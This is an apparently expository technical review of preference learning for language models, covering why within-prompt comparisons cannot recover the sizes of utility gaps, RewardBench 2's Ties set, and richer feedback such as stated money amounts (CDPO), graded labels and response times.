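Under this formula, a response with utility 0.9 beats one with utility 0.3 in 75 percent of answers. A response with utility 0.03 beats one with utility 0.01 equally often, although the gap is 0.02 instead of 0.6. The frequencies determine the ratios between utilities within a prompt, but dividing all the utilities on that prompt by 30 would not change any frequency.

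The proof uses the same random groups but multiplies all utilities on the unimportant prompts by a tiny number. Those prompts then contribute almost nothing to either model, so the proof can use as many groups as there are circuits. The ratio grows in proportion to m instead of √m, apart from logarithmic factors.

This construction fails under the logistic formula, where a frequency of 75 percent always means a gap of ln 3 in units of noise. Theorem 3.4 is therefore consistent with the positive results for logistic noise, but it shows how much those results depend on the logistic formula, because with linear scores a person's errors grow in proportion to the stakes.

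### Backtracking as a compromise candidate

Zhao and colleagues use their theory to explain why preference training has improved reasoning less than reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as whether a final answer is correct. Their main example is backtracking, in which a model stops, reconsiders an earlier step and tries again. They examined responses to ten problems from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and found that the vast majority of its backtracking corrected nothing. They argue that it is hard for models to detect when backtracking is necessary, so training mostly determines how much a model backtracks overall.

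Suppose backtracking corrects a wrong answer on 10 percent of prompts, raising utility by 1. On the other 90 percent it only makes the response longer, which lowers utility by 0.05. The direct answer wins 90 percent of comparisons, yet backtracking raises average utility by 0.055. If the extra length lowered utility by 0.2 instead, backtracking would lower average utility by 0.08, but the comparison results would be the same. A 10-comparison could distinguish these cases by setting one corrected answer against nine needlessly long ones.

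To test what labelers would prefer, the team selected 50 problems from each of the MATH and LiveBench benchmarks and generated pairs of correct responses, one with backtracking and one without. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, served as the labeler.

| Pairs compared | Labeling instructions | Direct answer preferred, MATH | Direct answer preferred, LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest direct and longest backtracking | Similar to InstructGPT's | 78% | 52% |
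| Shortest direct and longest backtracking | Minimal | 94% | 70% |
| Shortest direct and shortest backtracking | Similar to InstructGPT's | 72% | 56% |
| Shortest direct and shortest backtracking | Minimal | 78% | 70% |

The preference for direct answers is clear on MATH, but with the fuller instructions it is slight on LiveBench. Both responses in every pair were correct, so the experiment left out problems where backtracking turns a wrong answer into a correct one. A real dataset would include such problems, and labelers would presumably prefer backtracking there. The experiment also measured only a simulated labeler's choices, not their effect on a model trained on them.

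A separate test supports the idea that reasoning models learn generally robust strategies. The team inserted the word "not" into models' reasoning every 100 tokens (words or parts of words). On 25 problems, the accuracy of an ordinary instruction-following model fell from 40 to 28 percent, while a model trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning stayed at 56 percent. Deleting characters reduced the second model's accuracy to 48 percent.

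### Two models and two prompts

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* proves its impossibility result without assuming anything about circuits. It starts from a developer's preferences between whole language models. If these satisfy the standard axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, the value of a model is the sum, over prompts and responses, of each response's utility times the probability that the model gives it. The utilities are unique up to a single positive scale factor and a constant for each prompt, which unlimited k-comparisons also leave undetermined.

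The proof of Theorem 4.1 needs only two reachable models that differ on two prompts. The first model is better on prompt 1 and the second is better on prompt 2. Two developers agree on the better response to each prompt, but one cares more about prompt 1 and the other about prompt 2. Their answers are identical, so an algorithm that picks one model from the data must pick the wrong model for one of the developers.

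If training could also reach a model that gave the better response to both prompts, both developers would prefer it. The theorem therefore depends on misspecification, and it doesn't quantify how much utility the wrong choice loses. Neither this proof nor Zhao and colleagues' proof involves labelers disagreeing about which response is better.

The paper also looks for trade-offs in a real training run with direct preference optimization (DPO). The average loss on 100 validation prompts fell, but for 27 percent of them the loss ended higher than it started. The paper interprets this to mean that training trades off some prompts against others without any information about which ones matter more.

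The measurement is weaker evidence than it appears. In standard DPO, the starting model is also the reference model, so every pair begins with a loss of ln 2. The loss rises above ln 2 only if training makes the rejected response more likely relative to the chosen one. This happened on 27 of the 100 prompts, but limited capacity may not be the cause. Validation prompts aren't in the training data, so the model may have generalized badly, and some labels may have been wrong. A better test would be whether a model can learn those 27 preferences without getting others wrong.

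In another experiment in the paper, labelers chose directly between two models that differed on only three prompts, and also compared the responses to each prompt. Using only the response comparisons, DPO selected the model the labeler preferred, or one they liked equally, in 83 percent of 401 cases. A version that used stated amounts of money did so in 90 percent.

Counting wins could do about as well as DPO, which had a success rate of 83 percent. If each model is equally likely to win each prompt, and the gap sizes are independent of which model wins, the model with more wins has the higher total utility in 81 percent of cases when the gaps are exponentially distributed and 88 percent when they are uniformly distributed. DPO's success rate is therefore not evidence that it inferred the gap sizes.

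### The same argument at k = 1

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) gave earlier examples in which comparisons don't determine the best policy. In its Lemma 3, a person always prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and outcome 2 to outcome 3. An agent must choose between outcome 2 for certain and an even chance of outcomes 1 and 3. The person would give the same answers whether the rewards were 0.5, 0 and −1, which make the certain outcome better, or 1, 0 and −0.5, which make the gamble better.

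Lemma 2 allows noisy answers but assumes the learner doesn't know the link function. Suppose outcome 1 beats outcome 2 in 70 percent of answers, outcome 2 beats outcome 3 in 80 percent, and outcome 1 beats outcome 3 in 90.3 percent. A logistic link function fits these frequencies with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386, and one made of straight-line segments fits them with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3.

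Now let the agent choose between outcome 2 and a gamble with a 61 percent chance of outcome 1 and a 39 percent chance of outcome 3. The gamble has an expected reward of −0.024 under the logistic formula and 0.005 under the other, so the formulas disagree about whether to take it. (The printed proof swaps the two probabilities, which would make outcome 2 better under both formulas.)

The main result of Wang and colleagues is that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can learn from preferences if it tolerates small errors in the rewards. Their method compares each new course of behavior with a fixed reference, repeats the question, and converts the frequency of each answer into a reward for the algorithm to use. It skips the question if all reward functions that fit the earlier answers nearly agree on that reward. The method requires a known link function whose slope never falls below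 some α, and the number of answers it needs grows as 1/α². With logistic noise, α can shrink exponentially with the length of the task.

All these negative results use the argument behind the 1/k bound, in which utility functions with the same answers have different best rules:

| Result | Questions | Decision class in the proof | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatia and colleagues, Theorem 3 | k-comparisons, k of at least 2 | Two rules, with a new problem for each k | At least c/k |
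| Wang and colleagues, Lemma 3 | Comparisons of two outcomes | A certain outcome or a gamble | Above zero, no rate |
| *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Theorem 4.1 | Within-context comparisons | Two models that differ on two prompts | Above zero, no rate |
| Zhao and colleagues, Theorem 3.3 | Within-context comparisons | Any model that must route many prompts together | A ratio of order √m |

Zhao and colleagues add the most to the earlier theory. Bhatia and colleagues choose a decision class that makes learning hard, whereas Theorem 3.3 shows that for any pretrained model, there is a utility function that makes learning hard. It also shows how the problem can worsen as the number of circuits grows.

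None of the language-model results covers questions that span several prompts, so they provide no evidence about the 1/k rate. Nearly equal gaps are also no harder to measure than other gaps in this setting, because error-free answers at k = 1 give no information about any gap ratio. If developers asked labelers to weigh two prompts against each other, labelers could identify the more serious mistake, and nearly equal gaps would become one of the hardest cases to measure.

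Work from 2026 has shifted towards how close a learner can get to the best policy. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, notes that a learned policy may still achieve high welfare even though comparisons can't identify exactly which response has the highest welfare. It reports that Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other, attains the best possible worst-case ratio for its model of feedback.

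*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* gives an example in which a policy that adapts its responses to the context achieves twice the welfare of the best policy that uses the same response probabilities in every context. A model that can distinguish more contexts may therefore gain more from doing so than it loses from not knowing the utility gaps.

### How reward models score equally good answers

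Some evidence on fitted gaps comes from questions with several correct answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 102 such prompts, called the Ties set. One prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, so "red" and "green" are equally good answers. This example involves nearly equal utilities rather than nearly equal gaps between utilities.

The Ties score has two parts. A reward model must score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the margin between correct and incorrect answers must exceed the spread among the correct ones. If a model gives the correct answers "red" and "green" rewards of 2.0 and 0.5, and a wrong answer 0, it passes the first part but fails the second, because the spread between the correct answers is 1.5 and the margin over the wrong answer is only 0.5.

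Among the 21 leading models listed when the benchmark came out, Ties scores ranged from 67.2 to 90.6 out of 100. A model's overall average was a poor predictor of its Ties score. Two models with similar overall averages, 75.5 and 76.1, scored 67.4 and 88.3 on Ties. The model with the highest overall average, 84.1, scored 81.2.

These results give some support to the view that fitted rewards contain information about gap sizes. The second part of the test compares two gaps, and error-free rankings can't determine which is larger. Bradley–Terry models probably pass it because the labels are noisy. If labelers split evenly between "red" and "green" but nearly always prefer a right answer to a wrong one, the fit gives a small gap to the first pair and a large one to the second. However, some of the high-scoring models are language models acting as judges, which may draw on other knowledge.

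A model that fails the test can do harm even though "red" and "green" are equally good. Malik and colleagues want the signal for correctness to be stronger than the signal that reduces variety among correct answers. Under a KL limit, moving a language model from "green" to "red" also uses part of the permitted change without improving anything.

The benchmark can't show whether rewards are on the right scale across prompts. Outside the Ties set, it measures how often a reward model picks the correct response out of four, and every mistake within a subject area counts equally. The overall score is an unweighted average of six areas. A reward model could therefore score perfectly while penalizing a spelling error as heavily as dangerous medical advice.

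Researchers still differ on whether to use the benchmark's Ties category. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) includes Ties among its six categories. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves it out because its judges must choose one best response and so cannot rate answers as equally good.

The scale across prompts doesn't matter in best-of-N sampling, where a developer generates N responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. Ranking the responses to each prompt correctly is enough. Malik and colleagues find that benchmark scores correlate strongly with performance in best-of-N sampling. For RLHF, they warn that the highest-scoring reward model may not produce the best language model, and that results can fall significantly if the reward model and language model come from different families. Wrong scales across prompts could also contribute to this difference between best-of-N sampling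 and RLHF, but the experiments don't test that.

### How much the limit matters in practice

Preference training works for many purposes, and Zhao and colleagues count instruction following and safety training among its successes. The theory offers a plausible explanation. Answering the user's question is useful on almost every prompt, and learning to do so on one prompt rarely makes a model worse on another. The decision class is then close to well specified, so the sizes of the gaps have little effect on which model is best.

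Developers also have information beyond within-context comparisons, though it doesn't ensure that the weights are correct. They choose the prompts, and including safety prompts ten times as often has the same effect on the total reward as multiplying every gap on those prompts by ten. Many preference datasets record whether a preference is strong or weak, according to *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026). Verifiable rewards put mathematics and programming problems on a common scale of right and wrong.

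The limit is most likely to matter for general habits that a model can't confine to the prompts where they help, such as how much to check its work, how readily to refuse, or how often to ask for clarification. Such a habit may make responses slightly worse on most prompts but prevent a serious mistake on a few. Comparisons mainly record the frequent small losses, and a Bradley–Terry fit corrects for this only if labelers make fewer errors when the stakes are higher. More capable models may be able to apply these habits more selectively, which would reduce the harm even if developers kept collecting the same kind of data.

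## Feedback that carries the size of the gap

Standard preference data don't show how much the choice matters on each prompt, but developers can collect feedback that does. They can ask labelers to compare prompts by how much the choice matters, value the difference in money, or grade the strength of their preference. They can also record how long each choice takes. These methods differ in how much they reveal about the ratio between two utility gaps, what they assume about people, and how much extra work labelers have to do.

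### Weighing prompts against each other

In a 2-comparison for a language model, a labeler would see two prompts with two responses each. Suppose one user asks for the safe dose of a painkiller and gets either a correct or a dangerous answer, while another asks for a birthday message and gets either a charming or a dull one. The labeler chooses between the correct dose with the dull message and the dangerous dose with the charming message. This choice shows which utility gap is larger. Comparing one dose question with nine birthday messages in the same way would test whether the dose gap is more than nine times the message gap.

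The main burden on labelers is reading. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long responses to a deliberately difficult query. At that pace, a 2-comparison would take about 14 minutes, and a 10-comparison with ten different prompts would take about 70 minutes. Repeating a prompt takes less time, since the labeler needs to read only four responses to weigh one dose question against nine identical birthday requests.

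Bhatia and colleagues warn that answers may become noisier and more biased as k grows, but leave this effect for future work. Repeating prompts may not average out the noise, because someone who overestimates the gap on the birthday request will make the same error in all nine copies. The longer question then only moves the ratio at which the majority answer changes, which is still useful to a learner that doesn't know the noise formula.

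A simpler cross-prompt question needs no extra reading. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) showed annotators two prompts with one response each and asked which response answered its own prompt better. For summaries of Reddit posts, human annotators agreed 69 percent of the time when the responses shared a prompt and 62 percent when the prompts differed. For requests for help, agreement fell only from 70.1 to 68.8 percent. (The paper's text gives an average of 68 percent for different prompts, but these two figures average 65.4.) These results suggest that comparing across prompts can make answers less reliable, but they don't show what happens as k rises.

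These questions compare levels of utility, not gaps. A labeler may prefer a response because its prompt was easy to answer well, which is irrelevant to how the model should answer either prompt. Training on such comparisons still beat DPO trained on ordinary ones by 5.2 percentage points in win rate for summaries and 3.3 for dialogue. The gain may not come from information about stakes. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) also finds that cross-prompt comparisons improve reward models, but mainly when the responses to each prompt are too similar.

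One explanation is that other prompts supply responses of intermediate quality. A gap of 10 is very hard to measure directly under the Bradley–Terry model. Intermediate responses can split it into four gaps of 2.5, and measuring all four takes about a hundredth as many answers in total. This works only if the labeler judges responses to every prompt on one scale and with equal noise. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) likewise notes that cross-prompt annotation assumes a single reward function whose values are comparable across prompts.

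In reinforcement learning, comparing two trajectory segments comes closer to adding up gaps. Suppose one clip shows a robot bumping into a table three times and another shows it dropping a glass once. If the labeler judges each clip by its total reward, the answer shows whether one drop is worse than three bumps. The length of the clip limits how many events it can contain, much as k limits the number of contexts. This works only if the environment allows events to recur within a clip and the labeler adds them up, because a labeler who judges a clip by its worst moment would give the same answer for three bumps as for thirty.

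The choice between two language models in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* comes closest to a true k-comparison of language-model outputs. It amounted to a 3-comparison because the models differed on only three prompts.

### Adjustable probabilities

A lottery replaces copies of a prompt with a probability. The labeler is told that a user will send prompt 1 with probability t and prompt 2 otherwise, and must choose between a model that is right only on prompt 1 and a model that is right only on prompt 2. At the break-even value of t described earlier, the gaps g₁ and g₂ have the ratio

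g₂/g₁ = t/(1 − t)

The learner can set t with any precision, which has the same effect as removing the limit on k. Bhatia and colleagues therefore treat comparisons of lotteries as a special case of the ∞-comparison.

Suppose g₁ is known to be larger and the true ratio is 0.95. The labeler is then indifferent at t ≈ 0.487. The learner halves the remaining range with each question, trying t = 1/4, 3/8, 7/16, 15/32, 31/64 and 63/128. An error-free labeler prefers to be right on prompt 2 in the first five questions and on prompt 1 in the sixth. Those answers place the ratio between 0.939 and 0.969. As a k-comparison, the sixth question would take 128 places. Four more questions would narrow the range to a width of about 0.002.

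The labeler reads the four responses once, and then only the probability changes. But few people have a clear sense of the difference between 48.4 and 49.2 percent. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky also showed that people tend to overweight small probabilities and place a premium on certainty. The questions above avoid the premium on certainty because neither option guarantees a good response.

Distorted probabilities cause less error in the estimated ratio of two gaps when the gaps are nearly equal. Suppose a person compresses odds by raising them to the power 0.6, so odds of 1 to 9 feel like odds of about 1 to 4. The learner would then estimate a true ratio r as r^(1/0.6), which turns 0.95 into 0.92 but 0.1 into 0.02. The learner would still identify the larger gap correctly, because the compression leaves even odds unchanged.

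### Willingness to pay

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* asks labelers to state the gap as an amount of money. They mark the better of two responses, then enter the most they would happily pay to get it instead of the worse one. If the amounts on two prompts are $6 and $2, the learner takes the first gap to be three times the second, although no question included both prompts.

Five labelers, some undergraduates and some experienced freelancers, valued over 25,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's dialogue data. Each pair used in training had a valuation from only one labeler. In a small separate check, labelers agreed about 67 percent of the time. The labelers reported anecdotally that giving an amount made each label take 6 to 10 percent longer. In the research on text spans, annotators took 455 seconds to mark what they liked and disliked in both responses, only 9 percent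 longer than a simple choice took. A further question adds little work once someone has read two long responses.

The paper gives two examples, drawn at random from the high and low amounts. In the first, a user asks about common data structures, the worse response is just a spreadsheet error message, and the labeler valued the better response at 6.34. In the second, both responses explain the term "nuclear family" adequately, and the labeler valued the better one at 0.13. The first gap is about 49 times the second. A k-comparison of the two prompts would need about 50 places to establish a ratio that large.

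Theorem 4.2 in the paper states what such data make possible. Suppose the data cover every prompt and every pair of responses, and each amount equals the true gap. A reward model fitted to the amounts by least squares then recovers every gap exactly. The learner can add up the gaps that each reachable model wins or loses and pick the most preferred model. This avoids the impossibility result for ordinal data in Theorem 4.1. (The printed proof has a sign error in the squared term, but the argument holds once that is corrected.)

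The theorem assumes that utility is linear in money, so each extra dollar adds the same utility. If a labeler instead has a budget of $100 and logarithmic utility for the money they have left, they would pay $39 for a gap of 0.5 and $63 for a gap of 1. The second gap would then look 1.6 times as large as the first, although it is twice as large. For gaps of 0.01 and 0.02, they would pay $1.00 and $1.98, which is close to the correct ratio. Linearity is therefore a reasonable assumption when the amounts are small relative to the budget.

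A dollar is also worth more to some labelers than to others. The paper proposes dividing each labeler's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, which is correct only if every labeler's utility gaps have the same spread. The payments were hypothetical too, although the paper cites evidence that people state broadly similar amounts when real money is involved.

Stated amounts have no built-in limit like 1/k, but noise means that it still takes many answers to tell nearly equal gaps apart. If the amounts for each pair vary by 30 percent around the true gap and the larger gap is known, distinguishing it from one 5 percent smaller takes about 390 independent answers. With choices alone, it takes at least 9,900 under the Bradley–Terry model.

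The 55.92 percent reduction in squared error when predicting held-out amounts, compared with predicting them from ordinal choices, shows only that the amounts contain something a model can learn, not that they equal utility. The amounts would be just as predictable if labelers consistently overvalued a friendly tone.

### Training on stated amounts

The paper's training method is cardinal direct preference optimization (CDPO). Ordinary DPO uses each pair only to make the preferred response more likely relative to the other. CDPO also sets a target for how much more likely, in proportion to the stated amount, so pairs with large gaps have more influence on training.

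In the experiment with models that differed on three prompts, CDPO succeeded in 90.27 percent of the 401 cases and DPO in 83.29 percent. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, where CDPO's success rate was 91.67 percent and DPO's was 33.33 percent. Either choice counts as correct when the labeler has no preference, and the rates imply that this happened in 12 of the 48 cases. In the other 36, CDPO was right 32 times and DPO four times. The researchers had piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded one that looked promising, so CDPO's advantage may be somewhat overstated.

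In a second experiment, with simulated preferences, an existing reward model supplied the exact gap for CDPO and only its sign for DPO. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with each method. CDPO earned a 50 percent higher average reward, and it was further ahead after 2,000 training steps than DPO was after more than 14,000. Its advantage was greatest on pairs with large gaps. Real labelers can't supply exact gaps, so these results are closer to an upper limit on the benefit.

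The third experiment trained the same model on the labelers' own answers:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
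| Win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO gets about as many pairs right as DPO, but it does better on the pairs that matter more and worse on style. Information about gap sizes should produce this trade-off. The paper describes the Arena-Hard result as almost 55 percent more wins, a difference of 2.1 percentage points.

The size of the effect depends heavily on β, which controls how close training keeps a model to its starting point. Lowering β from the table's 0.1 to 0.01 increases CDPO's lead on the measure weighted by stated amounts from 3.9 to 28.4 points. With β = 0.25, both methods favor the preferred response only 34 percent of the time. The paper reports standard errors for the first experiment but not for this one. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two methods differ by less than half a point.

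### Graded labels

Many developers already ask labelers whether a response is slightly or much better. Such grades take little effort, but they reveal less about the utility gap than an amount of money would. If a labeler applied the same cut-off on every prompt, a "much better" pair would have a larger gap than a "slightly better" one. The learner still couldn't tell how many times larger, and two nearly equal gaps would usually get the same grade.

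In practice, the cut-off may depend on the prompt. Under the *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) instructions, annotators should choose "much better" when one answer is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake. A wrong date in a quiz answer and a wrong dose in medical advice both fit this description. Annotators who follow the instructions record the quality difference within each prompt, regardless of what is at stake for the user.

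*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method that relies only on the order of preference strengths. The method groups comparisons that are likely to share a scale, such as those from one annotator, and sorts each group from strongest to weakest. The reward model then learns to assign larger reward differences to stronger preferences. If the order is correct, the learner gets the same kind of information as it would from 2-comparisons of the gaps.

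One test of the method used MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair of responses. Using the annotators' grades of "slight" and "clear" raised the score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by only 0.6 points over a Bradley–Terry model, which could easily be chance (p = 0.414). Using the level of agreement among the four annotators raised it by 3.0 points. Measuring agreement this way requires four labels per pair. Agreement depends on both the size of the gap and differences between people, so a pair on which half the annotators strongly prefer one response and half strongly prefer the other looks the same as a near tie.

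People's grades do seem to partly reflect how firm their preferences are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same responses again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 34 of the 46 cases they had graded "much better" (73.9 percent) and 17 of the 29 they had graded "slightly better" (58.6 percent). If the two answers were independent, these rates would correspond to Bradley–Terry gaps of about 1.7 and 0.9. But the sample is too small to rule out chance.

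The many reversals also raise the more basic question of whether annotators have preferences to measure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotators hold stable preferences, others form weak ones during the task, and some answer without having any. A finer scale can't recover the size of a gap for annotators in the last group.

### Response times

People usually choose faster when they have a strong preference, so the time they take can reveal the size of the gap without an extra question. Most work on this uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until the total reaches a boundary at a or −a, then picks the corresponding option. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a rate v, which is the utility gap. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with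 Response Time*, give the two resulting formulas:

- probability of choosing the better option = σ(2av)
- average decision time = a·tanh(av)/v

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a gap of 2av. If a choice of the better option counts as +1 and a choice of the worse one as −1, the two formulas together imply that the average choice divided by the average time is v/a. If a is the same for every prompt, the learner can use this ratio to compare gaps across prompts.

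The following table adds decision times to the earlier calculation for telling a known gap g from one 5 percent smaller. Here a = 1, so g = 2v. The information from each timed answer is half the squared difference between the two drift rates, multiplied by the average decision time.

| Gap g | Better option chosen | Average decision time | Answers needed, choices only | Answers needed, choices and times |
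|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.999 | 1.7 million | 1.7 million |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.924 | 22,000 | 19,000 |
| 2.4 | 91.7% | 0.695 | 9,900 | 4,300 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.332 | 49,000 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.200 | 950,000 | 870 |

Response times add almost no information about a near tie, but they make large gaps much easier to measure. When g is 10, the person almost never makes a mistake, yet they still take 5 percent longer if the gap is 5 percent smaller. Sawarni and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear rewards. The estimation error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when only choices are used, but only polynomially when response times are included.

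With only one answer per pair, the learner can't observe average times directly. Sawarni and colleagues first make rough estimates of the rewards and average times, then refit the rewards with a loss function designed so that small errors in those estimates largely cancel. The method beat training on choices alone in their tests, including one based on about 500,000 generated images. But they simulated all the choices and times with the drift-diffusion model, so the tests don't show whether real people follow that model.

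Response times can also help when labelers disagree. Suppose 70 percent of labelers prefer response A with a drift of 0.5 and 30 percent prefer B with a drift of 1.5. The average drift favors B by 0.1, but A wins 52.6 percent of the choices. The labelers who prefer B decide faster, which shows that their preference is stronger. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learner can recover the average drift by weighting each choice by its response time, even if every labeler is anonymous and answers only once. The learner can estimate the boundary from the same data if all labelers share it.

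The method was tested on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. Its estimate of the average preference pointed about 4 degrees away from the target, compared with 6 or 7 degrees for Bradley–Terry. The target was an average of Bradley–Terry fits to each person's choices, so it isn't an independent measure of what people wanted.

The evidence so far does not support using response time to measure preference strength for language-model responses. Kaufmann and colleagues found that it was not a useful signal in MultiPref, and suggest that annotators' other tasks, such as grading and justifying their choices, obscured the relationship. In their simulations, where response times did depend on the utility gap, their method matched Bradley–Terry with 61 to 83 percent as much data.

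Reading time is another obstacle. Suppose people in the text-span research spent 400 of the 419 seconds reading and 19 deciding. A 5 percent error in the estimated reading time would be 20 seconds, which is longer than the decision. Sawarni and colleagues' method tolerates small errors in this estimate, but not errors as large as the decision time.

The assumption of a common boundary is also doubtful when stakes differ. A careful labeler may want more evidence before choosing between two pieces of medical advice, which raises the boundary a. If a doubles while v stays the same, the estimated gap v/a halves, so the labeler's extra care would make the medical prompt look less important. The learner would also overestimate how much an obvious spelling error matters, because labelers spot it quickly.
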